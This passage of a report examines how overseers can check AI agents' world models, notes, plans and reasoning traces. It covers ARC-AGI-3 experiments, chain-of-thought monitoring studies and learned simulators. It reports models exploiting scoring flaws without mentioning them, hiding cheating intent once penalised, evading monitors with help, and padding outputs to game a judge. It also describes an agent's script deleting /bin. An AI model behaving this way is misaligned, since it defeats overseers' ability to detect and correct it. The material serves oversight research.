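| --- | --- | --- |
| Textual | A written description of the game | None |
| Executable | The description, plus a program and a planner in any format | None |
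| Simplification | The description, plus a program and a planner in any format | Repeated prompts to simplify and generalise the program |
| Verification | The description, plus a game engine, state reconstruction, renderer and planner with fixed interfaces | The same prompts, templates and checking programs |

All four variants could write and run Python, so the textual agents could use throwaway scripts. Each variant played each game once for every combination of model (GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5) and reasoning effort ("high" or "xhigh"), for a total of 400 playthroughs.

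The replay check in the verification variant covers every recorded attempt, from the first level to the current one. For each attempt, it reconstructs the starting state and draws the screen, a 64 × 64 grid in which all 4,096 cells must match the recording. It then feeds in the recorded actions one at a time. After each action, the program must correctly predict whether the level is still running, completed or lost, and while the level is running, the whole screen must match again. The check skips the frames of short animations and compares only the settled picture at the end. A program could pass by looking up the answers in the recording, so the instructions forbid loading past observations into the engine.

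For each completed level, a separate check requires the planner to find a series of actions that finishes the level in the simulation run by the agent's own program.

When an agent can't explain a detail on the screen, such as a counter that changes for no apparent reason, the harness lets it patch the picture for that frame so that the rest of the model stays usable. The checker reports each patch as a warning, and the instructions call it "modeling debt", a sign that some rule or hidden quantity is still missing. These warnings are one of the most useful parts of the design for an overseer, since few other systems list what the agent knows it can't explain. However, the list depends on the agent's cooperation, because the instructions tell it to run the checks after every change to the program but the harness does not enforce this.

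The table gives the average scores, with the number of unsolved levels out of 183 in brackets.

| Model and effort | Textual | Executable | Simplification | Verification |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.16 (85) | 33.54 (92) | 30.60 (88) | 39.16 (78) |
| GPT-5.4, xhigh | 40.67 (71) | 44.72 (73) | 53.10 (59) | 53.72 (45) |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.85 (36) | 51.16 (53) | 58.35 (34) | 65.64 (22) |
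| GPT-5.5, xhigh | 72.51 (17) | 69.70 (17) | 73.09 (14) | 74.78 (12) |

The verification variant scored highest in every row, beating the runner-up by between 0.62 and 6.79 points. Requiring the agent to keep a program, without the checks, raised the score by 4.05 points in one setting and lowered it in the other three, by as much as 7.69 points. Using a better model or more effort usually affected the score more than the choice of variant did.

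The verification variant also cost 1.82 to 3.26 times as much as the textual one. Rodionov measured cost in tokens, the units of text that a language model reads and writes, weighted by their relative prices.

A follow-up with GPT-5.6 Sol compared only these two variants, using a revised harness that also prompted agents, after repeated failures, to look for evidence they had overlooked.

| Variant and effort | Score | Unsolved levels | Total actions | Cost (millions of weighted tokens) |
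| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Textual, xhigh | 92.34 | 5 | – | 32.32 |
| Verification, xhigh | 98.97 | 0 | 8,347 | 90.75 |
| Textual, max | 95.97 | 0 | 10,111 | 30.60 |
| Verification, max | 98.77 | 0 | 7,758 | 103.49 |

The human baseline for all the levels together is 17,135 actions. At the highest effort, an agent with only a written description solved every level in 41% fewer actions, for less than a third of the cost of verification.

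Small differences in these tables deserve little weight, because each agent played each game only once. In one game, the verification variant scored 4.76 with GPT-5.5 at xhigh but 85.93 at the lower effort setting. A swing from 5 to 100 in one game moves the average by almost four points, more than the variant's 2.27-point lead over the textual one in that setting.

GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also came out after the games became public, so their training data may have included material about the games. Rodionov hid the names of the games and the benchmark, but a model could still recognise a game from its screen. The verification variant differs from the simplification variant in several ways, so its lead could come from the replay check, the templates or the fixed interfaces. No variant had verification without simplification.

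### Why an overseer may have to ask for the program

In several settings, the textual agents did nearly as well as the agents that had to keep a program, and sometimes they did better. If these results carry over to other work, a developer who cares about scores and costs has little reason to insist on a persistent program, so an overseer who wants one to inspect will have to require it.

The requirement need not add much to token use. The executable variant used between 18% fewer and 9% more weighted tokens than the textual one, so most of the increase came with simplification and verification. The loss of up to 7.69 points is a more serious objection, although with one run per game it's hard to say how much of that is noise.

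The requirement also makes review easier if it fixes the program's interfaces. In the executable variant, each agent chose its own file layout and way of representing the game, so a reviewer would have to work out how to run each program before testing it. The verification variant fixes the interfaces, so one checking tool works on every game, and a reviewer can run it without the agent's help. An organisation could require the interfaces and keep the recordings, then run the replay check itself on the tasks it cares about, instead of paying for the agent to run it after every edit.

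Even then, as with the clinic's queue model, a program that passes may have had no influence on what the agent did.

### Two programs that pass every replay

Suppose an agent in a game has come across a red door and a blue door and has recorded four attempts to open them. The red key opened the red door and the blue key opened the blue door. Without a key, both doors stayed shut. Two functions fit these records:

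```
def opens_a(key, door):
    return key is not None

def opens_b(key, door):
    return key == door
```

Both `key` and `door` hold a colour, and `key` is `None` if the agent isn't carrying a key. Any key opens any door in program A, but the colours have to match in program B.

| Key | Door | Recorded result | Program A | Program B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Red | Shut | Shut | Shut |
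| None | Blue | Shut | Shut | Shut |
| Red | Red | Open | Open | Open |
| Blue | Blue | Open | Open | Open |
| Blue | Red | No record | Open | Shut |
| Red | Blue | No record | Open | Shut |

Both programs draw the same picture at every recorded step, so comparing all 4,096 cells of the screen would not tell them apart. Recording the first four cases another thousand times would not either.

The next level has a red door, a blue key three steps away and a red key ten steps away. An agent with program A goes to the blue key, and one with program B goes to the red key. Both plans pass a planner check, since each works in the program that produced it. *Tycho* (2026), which describes another agent for ARC-AGI-3, likewise states that a successful plan establishes the route's consistency with the learned program, "not its correctness on unobserved environment transitions".

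The agent has to choose between A and B on some basis other than the recordings. A language model that has read about many games would probably guess that the colours must match, though an ARC Prize analysis that Rodionov cites found agents wrongly applying ideas from familiar games. Rodionov's simplification prompts favour A, because they tell the agent to remove distinctions that the evidence doesn't force, and so far nothing forces the distinction between colours. WorldCoder's optimism condition can also favour A. Under B, the agent can't reach the goal in a room with a red door and only a blue key, so the system rejects B and looks for a program under which it can. The agent then tries the blue key on the red door, which in a game is a low-risk way to find out whether the colours must match.

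A reader of either program alone would see one sensible line of code and no sign that there was a choice. *OPINE-World* (2026) describes a partial remedy. Its agent keeps a description in words, which can include several possible rules, alongside a program that can encode only one. An overseer who gets both can still read the alternatives the agent considered.

### How often recordings miss a rule

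*When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) measured the harm a missing rule can do, using a small chess-like game with an added tiebreak. If the game reaches 100 moves with both generals alive, the player with more pieces wins. The tiebreak decided about 2.5% of games between random players and about half of games between competent ones.

A language model received the rules without the tiebreak, plus records of about 40 random games, and wrote a program. In 20 attempts, nine programs passed the replay check. The tiebreak hadn't decided any of the recorded games in those nine attempts. In ten other attempts it had decided at least one, and the check rejected all ten programs. The nine that passed won 34.5% of their games against an opponent with the full rules, whereas evenly matched players would win about half.

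To isolate the effect of the tiebreak, Aguilar Martín also compared hand-written versions of the game with and without it. Leaving it out reduced the win rate by 9.1 percentage points, although a program without it was right about at least 98% of the positions its planner visited. The program's average accuracy was high because most positions were ordinary and the error affected only the few that decide the game.

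The paper sums up the risk in a formula:

danger = play cost × (1 − rarity)^N

Rarity is the chance that one recorded game triggers the rule, N is the number of recorded games, and play cost is the loss from not knowing the rule. With a rarity of 0.0253 and 40 games, the chance that every recording misses the rule is 0.9747⁴⁰, or about 36%. With a play cost of 0.091, the danger is 0.091 × 0.36, or roughly 3 percentage points. With 200 games, the chance of missing the rule falls below 1%, but if the rule comes up only once in a thousand games, that chance is 82%. The formula assumes that the recorded games are independent and come from the same kind of play. An agent's own history rarely meets these conditions, because the agent tends to repeat what has worked.

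Even when Aguilar Martín supplied extra transitions chosen to show the missing rule, the GPT-5-series models in the tests did not work out what it was. They were good at translating rules into code but poor at inferring a rule that nobody had written down. The replay check caught the fault whenever the recordings contained it, but an agent left to fix the fault alone might keep failing or, if the harness allows it, hide the mismatch without fixing its cause.

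Small, fully described environments are safer. For tic-tac-toe, Aguilar Martín took a program that had passed replay, compared it with the true game in all 5,478 reachable positions, and found no error that could affect a planner. This check requires the true rules and a manageable number of states. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) reports a similar success on three worlds with known rules, where programs exactly predicted all 24 test sequences of 20 steps each. With only 24 tests, however, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from 86% to 100%.

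### Choosing what to replay

The tiebreak example suggests testing a program in the situations its planner is likely to reach. Aguilar Martín demonstrated this with a purpose-built game in which players have to infer hidden information. A faulty program produced no mismatches in 8,156 checks on random play, then lost every game. When one of the 2,000 random playthroughs was replaced with one by a trusted planner, the check found four mismatches and rejected the program.

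That planner relied on knowledge of the real game, which an overseer of a new task usually doesn't have. *Agent2World* (Hu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) tests programs without that knowledge. One testing agent writes new tests for each program from the task description, and another tries to use the program as a player would, looking for goals that nobody can reach or states that contradict each other. These tests can expose a program that breaks its specification, but they would not show whether a blue key opens a red door if the description doesn't mention colours.

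The remaining option is to compare predictions with reality as the agent acts. Rodionov's first agent had a plan executor that predicted the screen each action would produce, took the action in the real game and stopped the plan at the first difference. The agent could bypass the executor, so an overseer who relied on such a tool would need the harness to enforce its use. In the door example, the tool would stop the agent with program A after one failed attempt, if the colours do have to match. In the clinic example, it would flag the problem only when the first patient had to wait, and by then the whole day would be booked.

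## Models and plans kept in text

Rodionov's textual agents kept no program of the game and often did nearly as well as the agents that had to keep one, so an overseer may have only prose to inspect. Anyone can get a program's predictions by running it, but a person has to work out what a note predicts by reading it, and two readers may disagree.

### Getting a language model to predict in words

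The simplest method is to have the model take notes. The harness prompts it to write down what each action seems to do, then includes the notes in later prompts. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent that tests its guesses about a game with short batches of actions. It keeps files of confirmed rules, ruled-out hypotheses and reusable scripts, which remain available when the conversation grows too long for the model to process at once. The system scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard of the 2026 ARC-AGI-3 competition. The ruled-out hypotheses are especially useful to an overseer. In the example of the red and blue doors, a reviewer could check whether the agent had tested "any key opens any door", rejected it, or never thought of it.

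Plans are more closely tied to the agent's actions than models are, but they often contain fewer predictions. The plan "Book nine patients an hour, then send the reminders" lists two actions but leaves out what the agent expects to happen. A harness can prompt the agent to write an expected result next to each step, which the overseer can then compare with the outcome.

Neither method makes the model consider alternatives. Hao, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model*, add a search. In their method, RAP (Reasoning via Planning), one language model plays both planner and simulator:

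1. Propose. The model reads a description of the current state and suggests several actions.
2. Predict. For a chosen action, the same model writes a description of the state that would follow.
3. Score. The system rates the step. Depending on the task, the rating may include how probable the model finds the action, how close the predicted state is to the goal, or how likely the model is to answer "yes" when asked whether the step is correct.
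4. Search. The system continues from the predicted state, passes the scores back up the tree, and starts another round from the top.

To decide which branch to explore, RAP uses a standard rule from Monte Carlo tree search. In state s, it picks the action a with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + w √(ln N(s) / N(s, a))

Q is the action's estimated value so far, N(s) is the number of visits to the state, N(s, a) is the number of times the search has tried the action there, and w sets how strongly the search favours actions it has tried less often.

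Hao and colleagues tested RAP on Blocksworld, a toy problem about stacking coloured blocks, using the now very old LLaMA-33B. With 20 rounds of search, it solved every two-step problem, 88% of the four-step problems and 42% of the six-step ones. The same model reasoning in words without a search solved 17%, 2% and none of them. The gain shows that the written predictions were good enough for planning with a few blocks. It is weaker evidence about a clinic, where a model that leaves long consultations out of its predictions will probably leave them out of its scoring too.

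### One search and what remains of it

Suppose an agent uses this kind of search to plan a morning at the clinic. The predictions and scores here are invented.

```
9:00, nobody waiting
|
+-- A   book nine an hour        "all booked, nobody waits at 10:00"     0.8
|   +-- A1  carry on at nine     "nobody waits at 11:00"                 0.9  <- chosen
|   +-- A2  leave 10:30 empty    "absorbs a long consultation,
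|                                 one patient unbooked"                  0.7
|
+-- B   book eight an hour       "nobody waits, one patient unbooked"    0.5
    +-- B1  add a slot at noon   "all booked, clinic finishes late"      0.4
```

After four rounds, the search has tried A three times, with an average score of 0.8, and B once, with a score of 0.5. With w = 1, the rule gives A a value of 0.8 + √(ln 4 / 3) ≈ 1.48 and B a value of 0.5 + √(ln 4 / 1) ≈ 1.68. The search therefore returns to B, despite its lower average score, and finds B1. B1 also scores badly, and the agent chooses A followed by A1.

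The model has now made five predictions. An overseer who receives only the finished schedule sees none of them. If the harness saves the winning path with its predicted states, the overseer sees two predictions, both that nobody waits. The other three are on discarded branches and are lost unless the harness stores the whole tree.

The important prediction in this case is in A2, the only place where a long consultation appears. The agent considered that possibility but gave the empty slot a low score because it meant one fewer appointment, so the clinic needs to change how the agent weighs waiting against unbooked patients. Someone who read only the winning path would conclude that the agent never considered a long consultation, and would instead tell it that consultations vary in length. The full tree here is a few hundred characters of text, so storage is no reason to throw it away.

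### Giving the planning to a solver

LLM+P, which Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2023) describe in the paper of that name, uses the language model only as a translator. A person first writes a domain file in PDDL, a formal planning language. The file lists the possible actions, the conditions each one requires and the changes it makes. The language model then turns the user's request into a problem file, such as this one for two blocks:

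```
(:init (on-table red) (on blue red) (clear blue) (arm-empty))
(:goal (on red blue))
```

A conventional planner searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal, and the language model translates that sequence back into English. In tests on seven robot-planning domains, the two together found optimal plans for most problems, while GPT-4 alone usually failed to produce a workable plan.

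For an overseer, the main difference from RAP is that the predictions come from the domain file. A reviewer can approve that file once, before any task, and the planner will apply it the same way every time. The reviewer then has to check only the translation, which is usually a few lines but can still be wrong. If the model leaves out `(on blue red)` and lists the red block as clear, the planner will return a plan that is correct only for a problem in which nothing is on top of the red block. Liu and colleagues found that most of LLM+P's failures came from faulty problem files, such as those with a missing initial condition.

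The method depends on somebody knowing the rules in advance. That may be realistic for a warehouse robot, but an agent in an unfamiliar game or booking system has to discover the rules as it works, and it usually records them in prose.

### What 160 runs looked like in words

In May 2026 ARC Prize, the foundation behind the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games, published a study of such prose, *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. It covers 160 replays and reasoning traces from one OpenAI model and one Anthropic model. The analysts downloaded the logs of every public game the two models had played and wrote a correct strategy for each game. They then asked coding agents to compare the reasoning with the strategy, step by step, and to look for patterns across games and models. A person checked the findings.

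The most common failure was to notice what an action did without working out what it was for. In the game cd82, Opus 4.7 had found by step 4 that one action rotated a container, and by step 6 that another poured or dipped paint. But it never combined the two into a plan to rotate the container and then dip it to copy the target pattern.

Both models also mistook new games for old ones such as Tetris, Frogger, Sokoban and Pong, and used their moves to test rules from those games. GPT-5.5 treated one game about combining keys as Breakout.

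In other runs, a model won a level without understanding why. The clearest example is ka59, where Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 actions. It wrote in its notes that a click teleported the active character, which was wrong, but the mistake didn't matter on that level. The second level required the player to match shapes and push them. Opus 4.7 adapted its wrong theory into "click each target to fill it" and never recovered, scoring 2.04% on the game.

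An overseer who checked only results would have approved the agent after level one. Someone who read the text and knew the rules could have spotted the error before it did any harm, which is a strong argument for reading the text. But the analysts had the advantage of a correct strategy to compare it with.

ARC Prize also found that the models failed in different ways. Opus 4.7 tended to settle on a wrong theory and act on it confidently. GPT-5.5 was more likely to mention the right idea but kept considering others. In a game about mirrored movement, it identified the mirror effect, then turned to theories based on Tetris, Frogger, Pong and Tower of Hanoi.

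Some of that drifting may have come from the test set-up. Two months later, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) showed that the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again on every turn. It could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but the oldest moves dropped out once the history grew too long. OpenAI tested the newer GPT-5.6 Sol, so applying this explanation to GPT-5.5 is only an inference.

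Another complication is that GPT-5.5 did not return its reasoning by default, so the analysts took its traces from separate runs in an "analysis mode" that prompted it to describe its thinking more explicitly. Those descriptions may differ from whatever guided the model in the scored runs.

### Scores since May

Newer models have far outperformed both of these. ARC Prize's main scores come from a semi-private set of games that it has not published, and it now uses two harnesses. According to its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the Standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep, while the Provider Adapter preserves the model's reasoning state and condenses long conversations.

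| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.18% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

The GPT-6 Astra figures are from *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which ARC Prize published in September. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives the scores by harness for the last two models and Gemini 4 Argon. ARC Prize's *Results* also lists 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 99.09% for Gemini 4 Carbon, but does not name the harness.

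Scores on the 25 public games are not comparable with these, since developers can study the games and tune a harness to them. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% with the official harness. When OpenAI kept the private reasoning and condensed old messages instead of deleting them, the score rose to 38.3%, with a sixth of the output. Zeng, Wang and colleagues report in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that the same model reached 95.35% with an elaborate harness. Like Rodionov's verification variant, their harness relies on a program of each game that is checked by replay. It scored 98.98% with Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5. For both scores, they used a stronger model or setting to rerun any game that scored below 80 and kept the better result, which raises the average somewhat.

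Models can score higher and still rely on familiar games. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes a separate private benchmark, Witness, on which Claude Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before its first move. In a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, Opus 5 scored below its predecessor. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize replied that one weak result could be an isolated case. Either way, a rule written before the first move can't have come from observation, and an overseer with a timestamped trace can see that.

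The difference between the two harnesses matters more for oversight than the records do. With the Standard harness, the model carries only text from one move to the next, and the tester can read it. The Provider Adapter also carries what ARC Prize calls an "opaque reasoning state", which the tester stores and returns but cannot read. For GPT-6 Astra, the best adapter run scored 37 points higher than the best standard one and cost about $7,000 less. Some of the gain probably comes from condensing the conversation. Still, a developer who wants the best agent at the lowest price will choose the adapter, even though an overseer can read less of what the model carries between moves.

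ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra wrote game mechanics as logical rules and invented its own shorthand to track the state and plan moves. Such notes are compact and may well be more precise than English, but reviewers have to learn the notation before they can check them.

### Whether the text guides the action

All of this assumes that the text reflects what the agent acts on. A chain of thought is the reasoning a language model writes before its answer or action. It is faithful if it reflects what produced that answer or action, and monitorable if a reader can use it to detect the behaviour they care about. Oversight through text can fail in three ways, and each needs a different remedy.

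A model may act on something it never writes down. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) measured this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours answer A or a file header that contains the answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint, correcting for switches that would have happened by chance. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%.

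The researchers also trained models in six environments where a flaw in the scoring rewarded wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the flaw in over 99% of cases, but in five of the six environments they mentioned it less than 2% of the time. Better logs would not help when the models don't mention the flaw, because there is no text about it to log. An overseer has to compare behaviour with and without the suspected influence, as the researchers did.

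An agent can also write a prediction and then not use it. In ka59, GPT-5.5 correctly identified two target outlines and a second character that the player could switch to, but never acted on this. One way to test whether an agent uses its text is to change the text and see whether the answer changes. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) cut models' reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it. On some tasks the answers usually changed, and on others they hardly did, so a result from one kind of task is weak evidence about another. An overseer could test the clinic agent by changing "nobody waits" to "patients wait 50 minutes" in its notes and asking for the schedule again.

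The text may also exist where the overseer can't read it. GPT-5.5's missing traces are one example and the adapter's reasoning state is another. Many products show a summary instead of the original reasoning, and a summary can easily omit a clause such as "assuming patients arrive evenly". Unless the organisation runs the model itself, only the provider can give the overseer access. Frieder used an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, and recorded the exact sequence of tokens on the server.

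### Reasoning that a model has to write down

The hint experiments may make text look less useful than it is. A model can use a hint without working anything out, so it doesn't need to mention the hint. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), a group from several AI companies and research institutes, make this argument in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. A language model can do only limited computation for each token it produces, so on a sufficiently hard task it has to write down intermediate results and read them back, using the text as working memory. Korbak and colleagues add that models often reason in words even when they don't need to, though they consider this a weaker safeguard.

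Several experiments support the argument. In *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), Emmons, Jenner and colleagues at Google DeepMind made the unwanted behaviour difficult enough that models had to write out their steps. The models could then hide the behaviour only with substantial help, such as detailed strategies written by people or repeated practice against the monitor. In 2025 METR, which evaluates AI systems, repeated the hint experiment with hints that took several steps to decode, and the models' reasoning almost always showed the decoding.

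In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) measured how much reading a model's reasoning helps a monitor detect cheating. They looked for two kinds of systematic cheating by a model being trained on coding tasks. A monitor that could read the reasoning caught 95% of the cases, compared with 60% for one that saw only the actions. When they penalised the model for thoughts that the monitor flagged, it kept cheating but learned to leave its intentions out of the text.

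The broadest of these measurements is *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2025), also from OpenAI, with 13 evaluations in 24 environments. It scores a monitor by

share of bad cases caught × share of harmless cases cleared

A monitor that catches 90% of the bad cases and clears 80% of the harmless ones scores 0.72, and one that flags everything scores 0. Monitors that read the reasoning generally did much better than those that saw only actions and answers, and longer reasoning was easier to monitor. Reinforcement learning at the scale used at the time did not noticeably reduce the scores. But these monitors had the full reasoning, so an outside organisation that receives only a summary can't assume it would do as well.

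*Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought* (2026) tests whether models can deliberately shape their reasoning. The researchers asked models to solve problems while following a rule about the text, such as answering a genetics question without writing "chromosome". Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed such rules 2.7% of the time in its reasoning and 61.9% of the time in its final answers. Control was weaker on harder problems and after more reinforcement learning, but stronger in larger models. The low rate in reasoning suggests that models of that generation would have trouble deliberately concealing their reasoning, but it has little bearing on assumptions that a model leaves out because it never examined them.

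How much a model needs to write down also depends on the model. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter when its reasoning effort was set to "none". The model could write text alongside its moves, so this doesn't prove that it played without written reasoning. But it suggests that a newer model may need much less reasoning to solve games that earlier models could not solve even with long reasoning. Whatever a model no longer needs to write down must be in its activations, which few overseers can inspect.

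The argument from necessity is therefore strongest for long calculations. If the clinic agent had to work out by hand how a queue builds up over three hours, it would probably write down the steps. But its mistake was to assume that every consultation takes six minutes, and a model can make that assumption in a single step without writing anything. A harness can prompt the agent to list its assumptions before it books anyone, and a reviewer can then check whether the list includes consultation length.

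## Learned simulators and their hidden states

A harness can prompt an agent that reasons in words to list its assumptions, but a learned simulator usually can't produce such a list. What the trained network keeps or drops is encoded across its weights. During a task, the network represents the current situation as a hidden state, a long list of unlabelled numbers. Some simulators also turn that state into a picture or a page of text that a person can check.

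### How a network rolls forward

Dreamer is a family of agents that learn to simulate games and control tasks. Its hidden state has two parts: a memory, h, of what has happened so far, and a code, z, for the present moment. *Dreamer-CDP* (2026) sets out the steps of the third version, DreamerV3, for a real observation x and an action a:

```
h_t = f(h_t-1, z_t-1, a_t-1)    update the memory with the last action
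z_t ~ q(z | h_t, x_t)           infer the code from memory and observation
x'_t ~ p(x | h_t, z_t)          redraw the observation
```

A rollout has no new observations, so the network can't use the second line. Instead, it samples the code from a distribution it predicts from the memory alone, p(z | h_t). *DreamTest* (2026), which adapts Dreamer's simulator to look for failures in trained agents, explains that the network learns this distribution during training by predicting the code without the current observation.

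A simulator trained on a clinic's past days could read the booking screen at nine o'clock and then predict what will happen at ten, eleven and noon without reading the screen again.

### Pictures, values and terminal output

According to *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026), Dreamer's network is trained to reconstruct observations, rewards and a signal for whether the episode continues, all from its hidden states. The decoder, which reconstructs the observations, can therefore produce a picture for every step of an imagined rollout.

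However, Dreamer generates most of its imagined rollouts before the task. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how these rollouts train two more networks: an actor, which picks actions, and a critic, which estimates how well things will go. The trained actor can then pick an action directly from the current hidden state, without a new rollout. An overseer who wants to see what the simulator predicts for Tuesday morning may have to generate the rollout, and the agent will not have used it.

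This way of training works well. *Mastering Diverse Control Tasks through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues) reports that DreamerV3, with a single configuration, outperformed specialised methods on over 150 tasks. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) reports that its successor, Dreamer 4, obtained diamonds in Minecraft, a task that takes over 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, after learning only from recordings and its own simulator. If the simulator had a fault, the actor could have learned a bad habit that no record of the actual game would explain.

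The pictures also depend on how the developers trained the decoder. *Dreamer-CDP* describes a variant that learns without redrawing its inputs. Its developers trained a separate decoder only to view the simulator's states, so the simulator was never trained to make them drawable. A blurred picture from such a decoder may mean that the state lacks the information or only that the decoder can't extract it. *SkyDreamer* (2025), a system for racing drones, instead decodes the state into privileged information, which is supplied for training and isn't directly available from the camera image. An overseer may find a few named quantities more useful than a picture.

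MuZero plans at every move but never has to predict what the board will look like. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, divide the work among three networks:

1. The representation network turns past observations into a hidden state.
2. The dynamics network takes a hidden state and a possible action, and returns the next hidden state and a predicted reward.
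3. The prediction network takes a hidden state and returns a policy (which actions look promising) and a value (how well the game is likely to go from here).

A Monte Carlo tree search applies the last two networks along many possible lines of play, running 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari games. The agent then favours the actions that the search visited most.

MuZero's developers trained its three networks only to predict the reward, policy and value. The hidden state doesn't have to match the real board or hold enough information to redraw it. Schrittwieser and colleagues write that the agent is free to "invent, internally, the rules or dynamics that lead to most accurate planning". MuZero matched AlphaZero, an earlier system that was given the rules, at Go, chess and shogi. The overseer gets a tree of moves with numbers attached, which shows what the agent considered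 and rejected but not the situation it predicted after each move. A clinic scheduler built this way could rate "book nine an hour" at 0.9 without predicting whether a queue would form.

To see what those hidden states contain, Guei, Ju and colleagues (*Demystifying MuZero Planning*, 2024) trained versions of MuZero for two board games and three Atari games, adding a decoder that redraws the board or screen from the hidden state. The decoder made no large or consistent difference to how well the agents played. The redrawn boards were accurate for the first few predicted steps and then blurred. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks, the ball was sometimes missing even from the picture of the current state.

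In Gomoku, where the first player to get five stones in a row wins, the search trees contained impossible positions. Some had a stone placed on an occupied point, and others came after a player had already won. In one branch, White completed five in a row after Black had done so, and the predicted value still correctly favored Black. Value predictions remained accurate for about ten steps past the end of the game. A reviewer who judged the agent by these positions would have greatly underestimated its skill at Gomoku.

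Guei and colleagues attribute this partly to averaging. The search combines the values of many predicted states, and in Go the errors went in both directions and largely cancelled out. Averaging has limits, though, and in Breakout and Ms. Pacman the agents played worse once the search used thousands of simulations per move.

Text simulators predict what a person at the keyboard would read. The Qwen Team's *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) presents language models trained on more than 10 million recorded interactions in seven kinds of environment, including terminals, websites and Android phones. The prediction is

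next output = f(c, all outputs so far, all actions so far)

where c is a prompt that describes the task and the starting state, such as the operating system, the installed software and the free disk space. The simulator reasons in words first and then writes the output. In one example, an agent runs a Python script and the simulator predicts the whole error message for running out of memory.

Another language model compared the predictions with the real outputs and rated them for format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism and quality. On a scale from 0 to 100, the larger simulator was rated 58.71 overall and 57.73 on terminal tasks. The same base model without the simulator training was rated 54.74 overall, and GPT-5.4 was rated 58.25. Factual accuracy improved the most during training but remained the lowest of the five ratings.

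For things that were on the machine before the session, such as software versions and existing files, the judge checks only that the prediction is plausible, because the simulator cannot determine what was actually there. A good score is therefore little evidence that these predictions are correct. The simulator also learned during training to insert phrases such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated", which raised its ratings without improving its predictions. The team countered this with automatic checks and stricter rules for the judge.

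| Simulator | What it predicts | What an overseer can look at | What stays out of sight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dreamer | The next hidden state, observation and reward, and whether the episode continues | A picture of each predicted step, if somebody generates the rollout | Anything in the state that the decoder doesn't draw |
| MuZero | Reward, promising actions and expected result | The search tree and its numbers | The predicted situation |
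| Qwen-AgentWorld | The next terminal output, tool response or screen description | The predicted text and the reasoning before it | Files, settings and processes that the text doesn't mention |

### Fifty steps at 98% accuracy

A simulator that is right 98% of the time sounds dependable. If the errors are independent of one another, the chance of a rollout with no errors in 50 steps is

0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36

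so nearly two rollouts in three contain at least one error.

| Accuracy per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 60% | 8% | 0.6% |
| 98% | 82% | 36% | 13% |
| 99.8% | 98% | 90% | 82% |

Errors are seldom independent. A wrong prediction becomes the starting point for the next one, so one error makes others more likely, and accuracy measured from correct starting points no longer applies. Errors can also cluster. If a simulator gets every step wrong on 2% of days and every step right on the others, its accuracy per step is still 98%, but 98% of its 50-step rollouts are perfect. The 36% figure assumes independent errors, so it isn't an estimate for any particular simulator, but it is a reason to test a simulator on rollouts as long as the ones the agent uses.

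Sequence length matters for MuZero, which is trained on sequences of five predicted steps. Guei and colleagues found that in Atari games, the redrawn screens followed the real ones over five steps but drifted away over longer sequences. In board games, they stayed close to real play for much longer.

Some errors also matter far more than others, as with the missing tiebreak rule in the chess-like game. A missing ball may lead the agent to make a bad move, whereas a smudged score in the corner of the screen has no effect on what it does next.

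### The missing workspace

A single wrong prediction can do damage. *False Prophets* (Imgrund, Wimbauer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that uses a text simulator to check commands before running them. Part of a deployment script is supposed to delete leftover build files from a project folder, which it finds through `$GITHUB_WORKSPACE`, a variable that GitHub's automated build service normally sets. The simulator predicts the result as if the variable were set, and the command looks safe. On the agent's machine the variable doesn't exist, so the shell puts nothing in its place. The path then leads to `/bin` instead of a folder inside the project, and the script deletes the system's basic programs, which are kept there.

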